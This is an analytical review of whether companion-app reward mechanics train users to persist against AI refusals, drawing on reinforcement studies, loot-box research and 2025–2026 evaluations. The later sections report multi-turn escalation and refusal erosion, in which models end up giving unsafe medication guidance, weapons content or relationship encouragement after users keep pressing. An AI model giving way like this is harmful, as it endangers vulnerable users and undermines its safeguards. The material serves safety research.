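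Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb's explanation in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials* is more favourable to the claim. They argue that animals learn something from the unrewarded trials themselves, and that the rate of reward is not what matters. An older theory suggests that animals learn to treat frustration as a cue to continue, because they feel frustrated when a trial goes unrewarded and then get a reward soon afterwards. If users learned this from a companion, the cue would be the experience of being refused, which they would have again with any assistant that turned them down.

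Either way, some of the user's attempts must first fail on the companion app, and none do if a meter goes up with every flirtatious remark. Good Rudi fits this condition better if its lapses into sexual content are unpredictable.

An app would also have to increase the effort it requires from users gradually. Ferster and Skinner found that pigeons could go straight from a reward for every peck to a reward for every 50 or 60 pecks, but had to work up to higher numbers in steps. A bird that had to peck many times too early could stop before it had earned enough food to keep it going. By analogy, someone used to a companion that agrees immediately would probably give up quickly on an assistant that almost never does. The most worrying design would be a character that gave in on the second request at first, then the fifth, then the twentieth.

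The effect is less dependable in people than the pigeon work might suggest. *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* points out that researchers have tested it mainly in animals, and Flora and Pavlik's *Conventional and reversed partial reinforcement effects* describes both the usual effect and a reversed one in humans. According to *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013), field research has failed to find the advantage that partial rewards show in the laboratory. In that paper's first experiment, partial rewards made people choose the promoted option more often after the rewards had stopped, but reduced its use by much more while the rewards lasted.

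In the second experiment, partial rewards increased the promoted behaviour overall when the alternative was poor and reduced it when the alternative was good. A companion user usually has a good alternative to pressing an assistant for a sexual scene, because they can go back to the companion. The result therefore gives some experimental support to the substitution explanation.

In the model that best fitted these results, people choose whatever worked best in the past after the same sequence of four outcomes. Someone who has just been refused four times in a row would therefore try again if a fifth try had often worked with the companion. If the companion had never refused them four times in a row, they would have learned nothing from it about what to do next.

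### Learned industriousness

The best theoretical case for carry-over is learned industriousness, the psychologist Robert Eisenberger's proposal that people can learn to value effort itself. Effort is normally unpleasant, but *Training Willpower* explains that if hard work regularly leads to a large reward, the feeling of effort comes to signal that a reward is on its way. Effort then becomes a secondary reinforcer, meaning that it is rewarding by association, and people put more of it into other tasks too. Someone who had learned to value effort from a stubborn character might find working around an assistant's refusal encouraging, where other people would find it tiresome.

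Eisenberger and his colleagues tested the theory on animals and people from the 1970s to the 1990s. In the basic design, they rewarded some subjects for a hard task and others for an easy one, then compared the two groups. *The pleasure of effort* reports that rats and children rewarded for the hard task worked harder and persisted longer afterwards.

That result might instead have occurred because people rewarded for succeeding at hard tasks became better at them or more confident. *The pleasure of effort* describes a newer experiment that addresses this by rewarding effort separately from success. Participants did memory tasks of varying difficulty, and the researchers based the size of the reward on how much effort heart and circulation readings indicated. The rewards made people more willing to take on effortful tasks afterwards. Other laboratory and online experiments also suggest that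 people can come to seek out effort even when it brings no immediate benefit, so the evidence is not limited to Eisenberger's work.

*Breaking Procrastination Down* offers weaker support. It compared about 240 people in three groups. One group divided a task into smaller parts and got rewards, another only divided the task, and a control group did neither. The reward group rated their enjoyment of effort at 5.39 on average, against 4.67 in the control group. The group that only divided the task averaged 4.90, which was not reliably different from either. The experiment therefore can't show that adding rewards increased enjoyment. It also measured enjoyment of the same task, so it doesn't show that the effect spread to a new one.

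Applying learned industriousness to jailbreaking has larger problems. In these experiments, people worked hard at something the researchers wanted them to do, and nobody had to override a refusal. The theory is also very general. If a companion taught users to value effort, they should also work harder at their jobs and homework, and it would be odd if the effect appeared only in chats with an assistant that refuses requests. A more industrious user might just as easily write the sexual scene themselves as keep pressing an assistant for it.

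Most companions also require too little effort for the theory to apply. Under the leaked rules, a user can reach Ani's intimate stage in one short chat, which is closer to the easy task than the hard one. The theory would fit much better if users spent weeks persuading a resistant character.

### Telling an assistant from a companion

Ferster and Skinner assumed that a reward strengthens a behaviour most under the exact conditions in which it was earned, and less under different ones. Discrimination training increases this difference. For example, the experimenter rewards pecks when the key is red and never when it is blue, until the pigeon pecks mostly or only at red. Pigeons could also learn two rules at once. One arrangement rewarded the first peck after five minutes when the key was red and every hundredth peck when it was green, with the colours alternating at random.

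Pigeons can learn to tell which rule applies from the colour of a light, so an adult should have little trouble telling an anime girlfriend with a score from an assistant that helps with email. The assistant has no meter or levels, and it can say plainly that it won't do what the user asked. These differences are the strongest reason to doubt carry-over, but the argument is weaker for products that look alike. Ferster and Skinner also studied "mixed" schedules, in which the rule changed but the key gave no sign of it. Ani is part of the same app as Grok's general assistant, so a user has fewer cues that different rules apply. If carry-over happens at all, it should be easier to find between Ani and Grok than between Ani and ChatGPT.

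Discrimination training also depends on the behaviour failing consistently in the second setting. Some assistants sometimes yield after several tries, which is itself partial reinforcement and would give the user a reason to keep pressing that is unrelated to the companion.

Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains that during extinction an animal learns to hold a behaviour back, but its original learning is not erased. The new learning is tied to the place where it happened. Bouton's laboratory tests this with experimental boxes that look, smell and feel different. When an animal stops responding in one box and then moves to another, the old behaviour can return, which is called the renewal effect. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* notes that researchers have found renewal in humans,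 rodents and pigeons.

By analogy, if a companion user pushes an assistant's limits, gets nowhere and stops, that experience might do little to stop them from pushing a different assistant a month later, or from continuing to push the companion. Each new model could bring another short burst of retries.

Context-dependence is therefore not a straightforward argument against carry-over. *Minding the Gap*, a paper on treating addiction, points out that learned responses spread readily to new settings, while extinction, the fading of a response that is no longer rewarded, tends to hold only in the setting where it happened. Patients may stop craving a drug in the clinic, for example, and start again at home. The same limit is a mild problem for AI companies, since firm refusals by one assistant would do little to stop users from pressing the next. The research does suggest that users should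 press less over time on any assistant that never rewards it.

How far a user generalises also depends on what they count as the same situation. The title of the pigeon study says that the animals learn what the extinction context is, rather than simply taking it from their surroundings. Users who see a companion as a girlfriend and an assistant as office software probably won't lump the two together, but those who think of every chatbot as "an AI" may.

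### Progress bars and the goal gradient

Some of what looks like a habit of persistence in companion apps may only be users speeding up as they near a reward. In the 1930s, the psychologist Clark Hull found that rats ran faster the closer they got to food at the end of a runway, a pattern called the goal-gradient effect. Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) tested for it among customers of a university café who got a free coffee after buying ten.

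Researchers collected 949 completed coffee loyalty cards, covering nearly 10,000 purchases. As customers filled their cards, the average gap between purchases fell by 0.7 days, or 20%, from the first gap to the last. A growing coffee habit could also have caused this, but a habit should have carried over from one card to the next. The researchers therefore looked at 110 customers who went on to fill a second card. These customers were buying a coffee about every 2.1 days by the end of the first card. The gap rose to 3.1 days at the start of the second card, then shrank again.

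The researchers also paid 42 customers a fixed amount to carry a card that earned no free coffee. These customers slowed down as their cards filled. The comparison is slightly unfair, because someone with nothing to gain from a stamp may forget to ask for one, but the result fits the idea that the approaching reward caused the other customers to speed up.

Kivetz and colleagues measured distance from the goal as the share of the work still to do:

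d = (r − n) / r

Here r is the total required and n is the amount already done. To test whether the remaining share affects people, the researchers gave 108 customers either an ordinary ten-stamp card or a twelve-stamp card with two stamps already on it. Both groups had to buy ten coffees, but the remaining share was 1.0 on the first card and 10/12, or 0.83, on the second. Customers with the head start finished in an average of 12.7 days, compared with 15.6 for the others. The effect also appeared online, where people who rated 51 songs for a $25 gift certificate came back sooner and rated more songs per visit as they neared the total.

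An affection meter or an experience count should produce the same effect. Ani's locked outfit button requires 200 experience points, so a user with 150 should be sending messages faster than one with 20, and the rate should fall after the unlock. Someone who sees a user become more persistent over several days of chat logs might conclude that the app had trained a habit, when the user was only speeding up as the unlock got closer. An assistant that refuses has no meter to fill, so the goal gradient gives no reason to expect users to press it.

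Users' behaviour just after an unlock should help show whether the meter or habit explains their persistence. If messages and attempts to push the character drop sharply, then increase as the next level approaches, the meter is probably responsible.

### What to expect from companion users

For the second link in the claim, these experiments predict that the habit will depend on how the app handles refusals. An app whose character sometimes refuses and sometimes gives in when asked again could well train users to persist. A visible meter that rises with every suitable message should mostly train users to follow its rules, and they should stop when it disappears. The second design looks more common, based on the evidence about how companion apps reward users, but nobody has tested a large number of characters with repeated requests.

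For the third link, the most plausible prediction is a short burst of retries when a companion user first uses an assistant that refuses. Someone who had learned to expect success one time in five, and assumed the assistant was similar, might try about fourteen times before the failures became hard to put down to bad luck, while someone whose companion had always agreed might stop after one. The burst should be larger when the two products look alike, and it could happen again with each new assistant. A lasting, general tendency to jailbreak would need more, such as a firm belief that all AI models eventually give in, or assistants that keep rewarding the attempts.

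There are good reasons to be cautious about these predictions. A pigeon's pecks are nearly identical, so after a failure it can only peck again. A person who retries a request usually rewords it, and the new version may succeed because it is clearer or less alarming. The person has then learned something about wording, which might make them better at getting round refusals without making them more persistent.

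Participants in laboratory extinction experiments also usually aren't told that the rewards have stopped. James and colleagues never told their players that the slot machine had stopped paying, so the players had to work it out from their losses. An AI assistant refuses in plain language and often gives a reason. The refusal might end the attempt immediately, especially if the user is embarrassed to have asked, or it might lead the user to argue.

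Laboratory volunteers may not behave as they would at home. Mohamed, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effects of Continuous vs. Partial Reinforcement on Extinction Performance*, ran an experiment with five adults because recent laboratory studies had found that people's behaviour changed surprisingly little when rewards stopped. People in a study may keep pressing a button because they think that is what they are there to do, whereas someone alone with a chatbot can close the window.

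The experiments also differ from companion use in length. Ferster and Skinner's pigeons often earned thousands of rewards on related schedules before the researchers treated their behaviour as settled, while the players in Nottingham had a single session. Some people talk to a companion every day for months, and those conversations matter far more to them than a 20p prize. That could produce a much stronger habit than any in the human experiments, but it also gives users more time to learn where the habit works.

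## Whether loot boxes lead players on to gambling

Loot boxes are the best-studied case of a commercial reward suspected of creating a habit that spreads to another activity. Players have bought them for years, so they are a more realistic test than a single laboratory session. People who spend more on loot boxes tend to have more gambling problems, and several studies have found that buyers are more likely than other players to gamble later. But the link is fairly small, and it is still unclear how much of it loot boxes cause.

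Typically, a player pays a few dollars for a virtual chest and the game picks the contents at random. Most chests hold something common, such as a plain outfit for the player's character, but a few hold a rare item that other players envy and may want to buy. The rare prizes come after an unpredictable number of purchases, as on a variable-ratio schedule. Some games also give boxes away as rewards for playing, but most of the research concerns paid ones. *Better than industry self-regulation* cites an academic count that found loot boxes in 36% of the most-played PC games on Steam, a large online games shop.

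Progress on an affection meter is fairly predictable and comes mostly from sending messages. A loot box buyer pays money, can't tell which purchase will bring the rare item, and may end up with something worthless.

### The link with problem gambling

Problem gambling is gambling so extreme that it damages someone's personal, family or working life. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, measured it in 7,422 adult gamers with nine standard questions, such as whether they had borrowed money to gamble. The 104 problem gamblers reported spending an average of between $20 and $40 a month on loot boxes, compared with between $1 and $10 for the 5,726 people without gambling problems. The severity of people's gambling problems accounted for about 5% of the variation in loot-box spending, but only 0.4% of the variation in spending on other in-game items.

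These gamers had volunteered through Reddit for a survey they knew was about loot boxes and gambling, which could have attracted people with a gambling problem. But *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (2019) found almost the same result among 1,172 gamers who did not know the survey's purpose. *Adolescents and loot boxes* (Zendle, Meyer and Over, 2019) found a stronger link among 1,155 people aged 16 to 18, putting the figure at 12%.

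Two later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found average correlations of 0.26 and 0.27 between loot-box spending and gambling problems, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 would mean that about 58% of players with above-average loot-box spending also had above-average gambling problems, compared with 42% of other players. These percentages are only a rough guide, because most players have no gambling problem and the real data are therefore more lopsided than a bell curve.

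The wording of the surveys could explain some of the link. Many players consider loot boxes gambling, so they may have loot boxes in mind when a survey asks about gambling problems. The survey would then be measuring the same thing twice. *To screen, or not to screen* (Xiao, Newall and James, 2023) tested this by randomly giving 2,027 people one of two surveys. One asked everybody the problem-gambling questions. The other listed what counted as gambling, said that loot boxes did not, and asked the questions only of people who had recently gambled. The link appeared in both groups, so misunderstanding is probably not the main explanation, although the first survey inflated the severity scores.

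### Whether buyers start gambling later

None of these surveys can show whether the loot box spending or the gambling came first. Brooks and Clark (2022), in *The gamblers of the future?*, questioned 415 young gamers who did not gamble and 221 who did, and questioned them again six months later. About 11% of the non-gamblers had started gambling, and those who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have done so. Spending on items that players could see before buying did not predict gambling, which counts against the explanation that some people spend freely on everything.

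In *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025) repeated the study with players aged 19 to 25 in British Columbia. They recruited through Reddit and a university esports server, and had to discard 60% of the 317 completed surveys, some of which had probably come from bots. That left 83 non-gamblers. Of the 54 who answered again after six months, seven had started gambling.

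With so few new gamblers, the ordinary statistical test could not rule out chance. Each doubling of loot-box spending was associated with 31% higher odds of starting to gamble, but the plausible range ran from 10% lower to 120% higher. The researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which updates an existing estimate with new data. Starting from the results of Brooks and Clark, they found 27% higher odds per doubling, with moderate evidence of a real effect. This in effect pools the two studies, and most of the support comes from the earlier, much larger one. The public announcement, Centre for Brain Health's *When gaming leads to gambling*, quotes Palmer as calling bigger spenders "significantly more likely to begin gambling later", which the ordinary test does not support.

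Non-gamblers in British Columbia spent a median of $15 on loot boxes in a year. If a player who spent that much had a 10% chance of starting to gamble within six months, a player who spent $127 would be three doublings higher on the researchers' scale. At 27% per doubling, the second player's odds would be about twice as high. That gives a chance of about 19%, so most players would not start gambling even at this fairly heavy level of spending.

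Loot-box spending also predicted how much the non-gamblers in British Columbia spent on gambling over the six months, and the ordinary test gave a clear result. But the average spend was too high for seven people to account for, so some participants who said they did not currently gamble must have been spending money on it, perhaps on the odd lottery ticket. They may have done so before the study too, since 35 of the original 83 had gambled at some point. So the result isn't good evidence that anyone moved from loot boxes to gambling.

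Drop-out adds to the uncertainty. Across the whole sample, people who dropped out had spent a median of $100 on loot boxes, compared with $50 for those who returned. The study lost many of its heaviest buyers, who would have been the most informative.

In the largest study of teenagers, *Loot box purchases and their relationship with internet gaming disorder*, González-Cabrera, Basterra-González and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,817 pupils at seven schools in Valencia, Spain, and matched 2,213 of them to a second survey six months later. Pupils who had bought loot boxes by the first survey were 2.28 times as likely as the others to report online gambling in the second. But this comparison includes pupils who were already gambling, and in the first survey buyers were already 2.87 times as likely as non-buyers to gamble online. If both groups had kept their existing habits, the second survey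 would have looked much the same.

A Belgian study deals with this problem better. Grosemans, De Cock and colleagues surveyed young people aged 10 to 17 twice, a year apart, and their publisher summarised the results in *Teens who play video games with gambling-like elements more likely to start* (2025). In a statistical model that followed changes in both activities, using gambling-like features at the start predicted more gambling a year later, while gambling at the start did not predict more use of the features. The effect was modest, and only 561 of the 2,289 participants in the first survey completed the second. The features included prize wheels, casino-style games and gambling videos as well as loot boxes, so the result isn't specific to loot boxes. Hibai López González, an outside researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adolescents who play video games with loot boxes and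 other gambling-like elements* (2025), adds that teenagers may under-report or over-report gambling depending on what their friends find acceptable.

Results are less consistent for adults than for adolescents. *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder*, a review of this research, found that all five long-term studies of adolescents supported the idea that gaming features or gambling adverts can lead to problem gambling. Of four such studies of adults, two supported it and two did not.

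Most studies also stop after six months or a year, so it is unclear how long any effect lasts. *Gambling-like gaming, offline leisure, and help-seeking in problematic gaming among Flemish adolescents* followed teenagers for two years. Those who used more gambling-like features had more symptoms of problem gaming after one year, but not after two. The study was about problem gaming, not gambling, but it is a reason to doubt that a short-term rise in gambling will become a lasting habit.

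### What causes the link

There are three main explanations for the link between loot boxes and gambling. Loot boxes might lead people to gamble, gamblers might be drawn to loot boxes, or a shared trait, such as impulsivity, might lead people to both. The third is like the selection explanation for companions and jailbreaking, in which a shared trait might lead people both to use these companions and to jailbreak other models.

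Spicer, Fullwood and colleagues (2022), in *Loot boxes and problem gambling*, surveyed 1,102 British adults who both bought loot boxes and gambled. Of the 377 who had bought loot boxes first, 20% said that this had contributed to their decision to gamble. Of the 696 who had gambled first, 20% said that gambling had influenced them to buy loot boxes. People who reported either influence were also more impulsive than the rest. All three explanations therefore get some support, as far as people can judge their own motives. But the survey left out everyone who had bought loot boxes and never gambled, so the first 20% figure is not the share of all buyers who go on to gamble because of loot boxes.

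In long-term studies, loot boxes come before gambling, but this order is weaker evidence that they lead to gambling than it seems. A 13-year-old can easily buy a loot box but in many places can't legally gamble until 18 or 19. Someone with a strong taste for games of chance would probably buy loot boxes first and gamble later, even if the loot boxes had no effect on the gambling. The same taste would explain why ordinary in-game purchases, which involve no chance, do not predict gambling. Brooks and Clark's comparison makes a general tendency to overspend a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out a specific liking for chance.

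Other findings also fit the idea that a shared trait underlies both loot-box buying and problem gambling. In *Buying video game loot boxes linked to higher rates of problem gambling* (2026), Petrova reports on a study of 3,709 Canadian adults who gambled and played video games. Over half of the loot-box buyers were at moderate or high risk of problem gambling, compared with about a fifth of the others, and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for other kinds of betting. But the buyers also reported more substance abuse and excessive online shopping, which loot boxes are unlikely to have caused. *Kid gamers to adult gamblers?*, which followed Irish children into adulthood, found that online gaming in general at 17 was associated with 1.4 times the odds of more frequent online gambling at 20. Some of the link between loot boxes and gambling may therefore reflect online gaming itself.

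There is some direct evidence that gamblers are drawn to loot boxes. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* found that problem gamblers spent less on *Heroes of the Storm* after its makers removed loot boxes. If they were simply careless with money, they should have kept spending on other items. The finding is tentative, because in one analysis the drop was no longer statistically significant after a correction for running several tests. It also covers only spending inside the game, not whether anyone gambled less afterwards.

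Only an experiment can separate the effect of loot boxes from the traits of the people who buy them. In *No effect of short term exposure to gambling like reward systems* (D'Amico, Drummond and colleagues, 2022), 153 adults played a sweet-matching game for 20 minutes. One group could spend coins earned in the game on a loot box containing one of three aids, chosen at random. A second group could buy the same aids directly, and a third had no rewards. Everyone then pumped up 30 simulated balloons, earning tokens with each pump but losing them if the balloon burst. If random rewards encourage risk-taking, the loot-box group should have pumped more.

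The three groups pumped about equally. In the comparison with no rewards, the data were roughly nine times as likely if loot boxes had no effect on risk-taking as if they increased it. In the comparison with direct purchases, the data were about eleven times as likely if there was no effect. This is fairly strong evidence against an immediate rise in general risk-taking, which is one way loot boxes could lead players on to gambling.

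It is much weaker evidence about gambling. The players spent only coins they had just earned, and on average they used four of the twelve rewards they bought. Years of buying with real money might have a different effect. The balloon task may also have been the wrong measure, because people's scores on it were unrelated to how riskily they said they used loot boxes in ordinary life. A habit of buying random prizes could lead someone to play slot machines without making them take more risks in the balloon task.

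Much of the link between loot boxes and gambling probably exists because both attract people who like chance. It is still plausible that loot boxes lead some players to gamble, especially teenagers, but any effect looks modest.

### How well the comparison with companions holds

Whether this research applies to companion apps depends on which feature of the app is under discussion.

| | Paid loot box | Level in a companion app | Chance draw in a companion app |
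|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gives | Money | Mostly messages and time | In-app currency |
| When the reward comes | After an unpredictable number of purchases | At a set score | After an unpredictable number of draws |
| Whether the user knows the reward beforehand | No | Often | No |
| Most similar activity elsewhere | Gambling | Working through the levels of a game | Gambling |

Chance draws, such as the cards in Linky, are already close to loot boxes. The evidence gives some reason to worry that they lead users to gamble, but no reason to think that they make users argue with an assistant. Even the gambling risk is uncertain for gacha draws like these. *Social communities in gacha gaming and adolescent problem gambling risk* notes that researchers have studied gacha games comparatively little in adolescents.

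Levels are more like the direct purchases that Brooks and Clark used as a comparison than like loot boxes. The user puts in a known amount of effort for a known reward, much as a player pays a fixed price for an outfit. Direct purchases did not predict later gambling once the researchers took loot boxes into account. If the same holds for companions, an affection meter that rises predictably should do little to create a habit that spreads to other AI models. This agrees with the laboratory work on reliable rewards and is probably the most useful thing that loot-box research adds to the question. Paradot is a partial exception, because its level sometimes jumps without explanation.

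A character that sometimes refuses and sometimes gives in would resemble a loot box more than a level does, whether or not the app keeps a score. Each attempt has an uncertain result and usually takes only a few seconds and no money, which removes the financial harm but also the main reason to stop. The speed of the result may matter too. *Surprisingly high prevalence rates of severe psychological distress among consumers* points out that problem gambling is not linked to less immediate random purchases, such as packs of collectable cards. A chatbot replies almost at once, so in this respect pressing a character to give in resembles opening a loot box.

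The two cases differ most in the second activity. Loot boxes and gambling both involve paying for a random prize, and gambling companies welcome new customers and pay out often enough to keep them. Someone who moves from a companion to an assistant is using a product that is supposed to refuse explicit requests. The link between loot boxes and gambling is modest even though the activities are so similar, so carry-over from companions to other models would probably be weaker, unless those models often complied.

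### Study designs that companion researchers could copy

Brooks and Clark's design would suit this question well. Researchers could recruit people who have never tried to jailbreak a model, record which companion features they use, and ask after six months and after a year whether they have tried. They would need to measure impulsivity at the start, and to compare users of unlock mechanics with people who use companions just as much but without those mechanics. To test the reverse path, they should also recruit people who jailbreak models but have no companion, and see whether they take one up later.

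If a survey asks how often someone keeps pressing an AI after it declines, many companion users will count their companion, so measures of companion use and of pressing will automatically rise together. Researchers would have to say exactly which products count, as Xiao and colleagues did with gambling. Chat logs would be better than memory, if participants agreed to share them.

The experiment by D'Amico and colleagues suggests adding a third group to the trial proposed at the start, in which people would get either a companion with an unlock mechanic or one with everything open. The third group could get a character that gives in unpredictably. If unpredictability is what matters, this group should press an assistant most when it refuses, and users of the unlock mechanic should press about as much as those who had everything open.

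Another approach is to reduce loot box buying and see whether gambling falls too. González-Cabrera, Caba-Machado and colleagues (2026), in *A Wise Intervention for Adolescents Who Purchase Loot Boxes (WISEBOx)*, tried out a programme with 38 teenagers who had bought loot boxes. Fewer reported buying any in the month afterwards than in the year before, but a month is a much shorter period, and there was no control group. A larger randomised trial that also tracked gambling would be a strong test of whether loot boxes cause it. A similar trial for AI companions would help some users cut down on an app with an unlock mechanic, then check how they respond to refusals from other AI models.

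Any of these studies would have to be large. Suppose 10% of people using a companion without an unlock mechanic start jailbreaking within six months, compared with 15% of those whose companion has one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 680 people in each group at the end. If a third dropped out, as in British Columbia, they would have to start with more than 1,000 in each.

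## Whether models give way when users persist

If companion users carry a habit of persistence to other AI models, it should fade unless persistence sometimes works there too. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that it works on many models, sometimes after a single follow-up. How often it works depends heavily on the model and on what the user asks for, and some refusals hold up well. Nearly all of these tests use scripted or simulated users, so they can show how models respond to persistence but not how persistent people are.

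### Clarification, inconsistency and erosion

Models sometimes answer after a refusal because the user has legitimately clarified the request. If a model refuses to tell a programmer how to kill a child process, it should be enough for the programmer to explain that this is a routine way of stopping part of a running program. Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 5 model tends to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in a conversation than previous models did. That should give people with a good reason an earlier chance to explain it.

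A model is inconsistent when, by chance, it refuses a request on one try and answers the same request on another. Refusal erosion is when the build-up of earlier messages in a conversation leads a model to grant a request that is no more acceptable than before.

A user who succeeds by explaining a request learns to explain, which is harmless. Inconsistent refusals reward users for sending the same request again, as those who sent blank messages in Kireyev's logs may have found. Refusals that erode during a conversation reward users for continuing to push, which is closest to what a companion that warms up over time might teach. These three patterns are hard to tell apart in a chat log, because a user who keeps pushing may also give reasons, and the model usually can't check whether they are true.

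### Asking again and hoping for a different answer

If every try has the same chance p of success, and no try affects the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try independently has a 5% chance of working, a user who tries ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of failing every time and about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Chance per try | Success within 3 tries | Within 10 tries | Within 20 tries |
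|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | 99% |

On these figures, a model that refuses 95% of the time will probably comply at least once if a user asks twenty times. But real tries are not independent, so the table may overstate or understate the user's chance of success.

The estimate will be too high if the 5% is an average over very different requests. If a model always grants 5% of requests and always refuses the rest, asking ten times is no better than asking once. If a quarter of requests have a 20% chance of success per try and the others have no chance, at least one of ten tries will succeed about 22% of the time.

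Real models seem closer to these uneven cases. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each. The runs used different random seeds and four temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's word choice is. An AI judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label across the 20 runs. The rest always got the same label, usually a refusal.

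The unstable requests were concentrated in areas where it is less clear what counts as harm. About 89% of requests for copyrighted material were highly unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, complied fully in about 6% of all runs, close to the 5% in the example. But it complied with 46% of copyright requests, which made up an eighth of the set. If both figures come from the same runs, copyright requests account for nearly all of the full compliance. Persistence would soon work for a user who wanted song lyrics, but not for one asking about self-harm.

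Larsen's figures probably overstate what an ordinary user would see. A changed label may only mean that a refusal became partial help, and some changes were mistakes by the judge. Most chatbot users also can't adjust the temperature. The models tested are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose inconsistency may be quite different.

Within a single conversation, each attempt affects later ones because the model reads the whole conversation before replying. An earlier refusal may make another more likely, and a partial concession may lead to a larger one. Users also reword their requests, sometimes improving them. Earlier chats may also affect a new one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that bring warning signs from one conversation into later ones, though only for serious risks of self-harm or harm to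 others.

### Refusal erosion in long conversations

Earlier studies of persistence mostly used conversations of three to ten turns, or looked for the most effective attack. One automated attack, by Russinovich and colleagues, succeeded on most tasks in fewer than five turns. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested how three open models from OpenAI, Meta and Google respond when a user keeps going. They used two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user and kept pursuing the request throughout. Llama Guard, a model that classifies content, labelled each reply as safe or unsafe.

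The models' first replies were safe 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and request. By the sixth reply, the rate had fallen to between 38% and 61%. In longer conversations, it was between 15% and 44% by the fifty-first reply.

All three models gave only safe first replies to the weapons request, but by the sixth reply, between 39% and 48% were unsafe. The chance of success rose as the conversation went on, so treating each request as an independent try describes the conversation poorly. A calculation that did this, using the first replies, would predict almost no successes however often the user asked.

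In the longest conversations, Llama Guard flagged fewer of the simulated user's messages over time but more of the model's replies, so the user becoming more aggressive doesn't fully explain the erosion. Salmani and Lewis think the model's earlier concessions may encourage later ones, but their experiment can't separate this from the effects of length or repetition. A mild message can also continue a harmful request, and the judge may have become stricter about replies as the conversation around them got worse. The study used only two requests and fairly small models, so it shows that severe erosion can happen but not how common it is.

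Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested larger commercial models in much shorter conversations. They wrote 500 scenarios in which someone with a serious medical problem says they will treat it themselves and asks for guidance on medication. The person then asks for the same guidance twice more in different words. These follow-ups were fixed in advance, so every model got the same ones regardless of its replies. An answer counted as unsafe if it helped the person carry out the plan, for instance by recommending a drug or giving a dose.

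| Model | Unsafe first replies | Unsafe second replies | Unsafe third replies | Conversations that began safely and later became unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 26% | 12% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 52% | 35% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 66% | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 34% | 72% | 60% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55% | 83% | 83% | 80% |
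| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 25% | 73% | 71% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 91% | 86% | 96% |

Across all eight models, 61% of the conversations that began safely later became unsafe. Chance alone would not produce this many, since about 26% of first replies were unsafe, and two more independent tries at that rate would produce an unsafe reply 46% of the time. Part of the difference may come from the wording of the follow-ups, since a model that paid too little attention to the opening message could mistake a follow-up for a general question.

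In more than half of the conversations that began safely, the second reply was unsafe. The most plausible form of carry-over is a short burst of retries, and on these requests even a single retry would often be rewarded. But about a fifth of the conversations with an unsafe second reply had a safe third one, so the user would receive only partial reinforcement.

The medical figures are fairly reliable as measurements. Two doctors checked 400 of the 4,000 conversations and found slightly more failures than the AI judge had. But the standard was strict, because a reply counted as unsafe even if it also urged the person to see a doctor. Jamil and Schmitt also tested the models without a system prompt and turned off extended reasoning where they could, so the same models may do better in a finished product.

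### Users who want a relationship

Companion users may press an assistant for affection as well as for forbidden content. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models go along with a user who keeps trying to turn the conversation into a relationship. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to play four users, including a student who wants help with homework and a recently widowed retiree making small talk. Each conversation began with an ordinary request and lasted up to 12 turns.

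The simulated user then escalated by treating the model as a person, expressing growing affection, becoming dependent on it for decisions and company, or doing all three at once. In a control version it did none of these. It was instructed to continue when the model objected, perhaps by a different route or after a pause. It could stop early only if the model had repeatedly refused, or had conceded so completely that nothing was left to ask for. Five runs of each combination produced 800 conversations.

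Two AI judges scored every reply from 0 to 3 on seven kinds of behaviour, such as returning the user's affection or encouraging the user to replace other people with the model. A 0 meant the reply kept a boundary, 1 that it was neutral, 2 that it mildly encouraged the relationship and 3 that it actively encouraged it. Singh and colleagues combined six of the seven scores into three measures: treating the model as a person, attachment, and dependency. They averaged these for an overall score, and counted a score of 2 or more on one of these measures as giving way.

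The results below come from the main judge. The last two columns cover only the conversations where the user escalated in all three ways.

| Model | Overall score, all conversations | Change in attachment score per turn | Median turn when attachment first reached 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.02 | Never |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | −0.01 | Never |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 | +0.04 | 8 |
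| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | +0.15 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | +0.31 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | +0.32 | 5 |
| Grok Fast (older) | 0.99 | +0.23 | 4 |

A model whose score rises 0.3 points a turn goes from neutral to mildly encouraging in three or four turns. When the user escalated in every way, the two Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash had overall scores above 1.5 by turn 12, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. GPT-5's score barely changed, and its median of 8 probably reflects only the few conversations in which it did give way. Late scores for the Claude models also need care, because many of their conversations had already ended in refusal and the scores cover only the rest.

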